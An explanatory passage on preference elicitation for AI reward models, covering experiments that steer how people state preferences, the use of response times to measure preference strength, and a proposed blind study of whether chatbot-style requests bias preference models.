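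The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a particular rule. In the first experiment, they showed people each route's score under that rule. In the second, they taught people to calculate the score. In the third, they only reworded the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Control groups got no such guidance.

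| Experiment | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores displayed | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then choices in a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

The algorithm usually learned better reward functions from these choices than from those of the control groups. One exception was the group trained to count points and tested in the same game, whose choices produced worse reward functions. In a follow-up with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, neither reworded question reliably shifted people towards the intended rule. Asking people which path they would rather start with was meant to make them consider likely outcomes, but it moved them towards judging decisions instead.

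One objection is that teaching people to choose as an algorithm expects also makes them adapt to a machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That is convincing in the game, where the researchers told everyone what each move, coin and goal was worth. But a traveller has no fixed table of points, and a question that emphasises one aspect of an answer could make them overlook another.

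Still, deliberate adaptation has an advantage over unnoticed adaptation, because the developer knows which rule people were asked to follow. A chatbot company could counter lowered standards the same way by asking, "Which answer would you prefer from a travel agent?", though this wording is untested. The methods would matter most for ratings of whole conversations, since the rules rarely differ when people compare single answers.

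### Timing the choice

Choices show which answer people prefer but not how strongly, and response times may help measure that strength. In a standard psychological model, a person gathers evidence for each option until the evidence reaches a threshold, and then chooses. Stronger preferences lead to faster choices on average.

Sun, Xu and Wei wanted a model to learn a new person's preferences from a few examples in its input, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this, however many examples the model is given. The table shows why. A choice of answer A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and times are in the model's own units.

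| Strength of preference for A | Share choosing A | Average choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.12 |

When the strength doubles from 2 to 4, the average choice rises by only about a quarter. The learner in the proof applies one fixed linear conversion to the choices it sees, and no such conversion can recover all these strengths. Adding time solves the problem:

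Strength = ½ × average choice / average time

For the last row, this gives ½ × 0.96 / 0.12 = 4.

The proof covers only this kind of learner, a simplified single-layer transformer. Other methods can sometimes recover the strength of a preference from choices alone. According to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), if everyone shares the same reward function, ordinary logistic regression can estimate it, in effect by working backwards from the percentages in the table.

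Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a full transformer. With simulated people unlike those in its training data, response times raised its accuracy from 69% to 88%. For real choices between foods, its accuracy on new people rose from 63% to 71% when it was given 16 examples. The theory assumes that people follow the psychological model, that reward depends linearly on known features of an answer, and that many people with identical preferences judge each pair.

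Response times could also help when a developer pools ratings from people who want different things. In the earlier hotel example, the mixed list had the highest average value, but training ranked the cheap list first because 60 of 100 people slightly preferred it. Those 60 should hesitate between the two lists, while the other 40 should quickly reject the cheap one. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can reveal a group's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The main result assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing.

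Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, although they would be very easy to record. Interpreting them would be harder, because people read at different speeds and get interrupted. Response times also can't reveal information that users leave out, such as a parent they never mentioned. A traveller who quickly accepts a tidy list because it seems good enough from a machine would appear to have a strong preference for lists.

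### A direct test

The comparison suggested earlier, between requests to a travel agent and to a chatbot, could measure the combined effect of lost detail and lowered standards. Researchers would recruit several thousand people with a real need, such as a trip to plan, including some who rarely use chatbots or have given up on them. Each person would type a request for help with that need to a human adviser and to a chatbot, a week or two apart and in random order. After each request, they would choose between the same pairs of answers, believing that whichever one they had just asked had written them. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

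They would then train a separate preference model on each kind of session, repeating the training several times in case one run turns out well by chance.

Both models would pick the best answer from the same set for each person in a new group. They would see only the request the person typed to the chatbot, because that is what a real system would receive. The person would then choose between the two picks without knowing which model had picked each answer or whether a human or a machine had written it.

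If adaptation does no harm, each model should win about half the time. The researchers should decide in advance how much bias counts as material, for instance a 55% win rate for the model trained on the adviser sessions. With 1,600 people making one choice each, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.5 percentage points either side of the result. A win rate of 58% would therefore show material bias, and 51% would rule out material bias on average. At 54%, there would be some bias, but it might be too small to matter.

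The average could hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose one person in ten left an important need out of their request to the chatbot, and this group prefers the adviser-trained model's picks 80% of the time. If everyone else is split evenly, the model's overall win rate is only 53%. The researchers should report results separately for people who told the adviser something they didn't tell the chatbot.

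To find where the bias comes from, researchers could train a third model on the chatbot requests, paired with the choices people made when they thought the adviser had written the answers. If it did as well as the adviser-trained model, lowered standards would be the main problem. If it did no better than the chatbot-trained model, lost detail would be the more likely cause. To test the effect of wording alone, researchers could shorten the adviser requests without removing facts. The people who wrote the requests should check the shortened versions, because GPT-4 sometimes changed the meaning of image prompts when it rewrote them.

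The researchers should also repeat the blind comparison with both models given the adviser requests. If the adviser-trained model does better only on those requests, retraining alone would do little for people who type "paris hotels", and the developer would first have to get them to give more detail.
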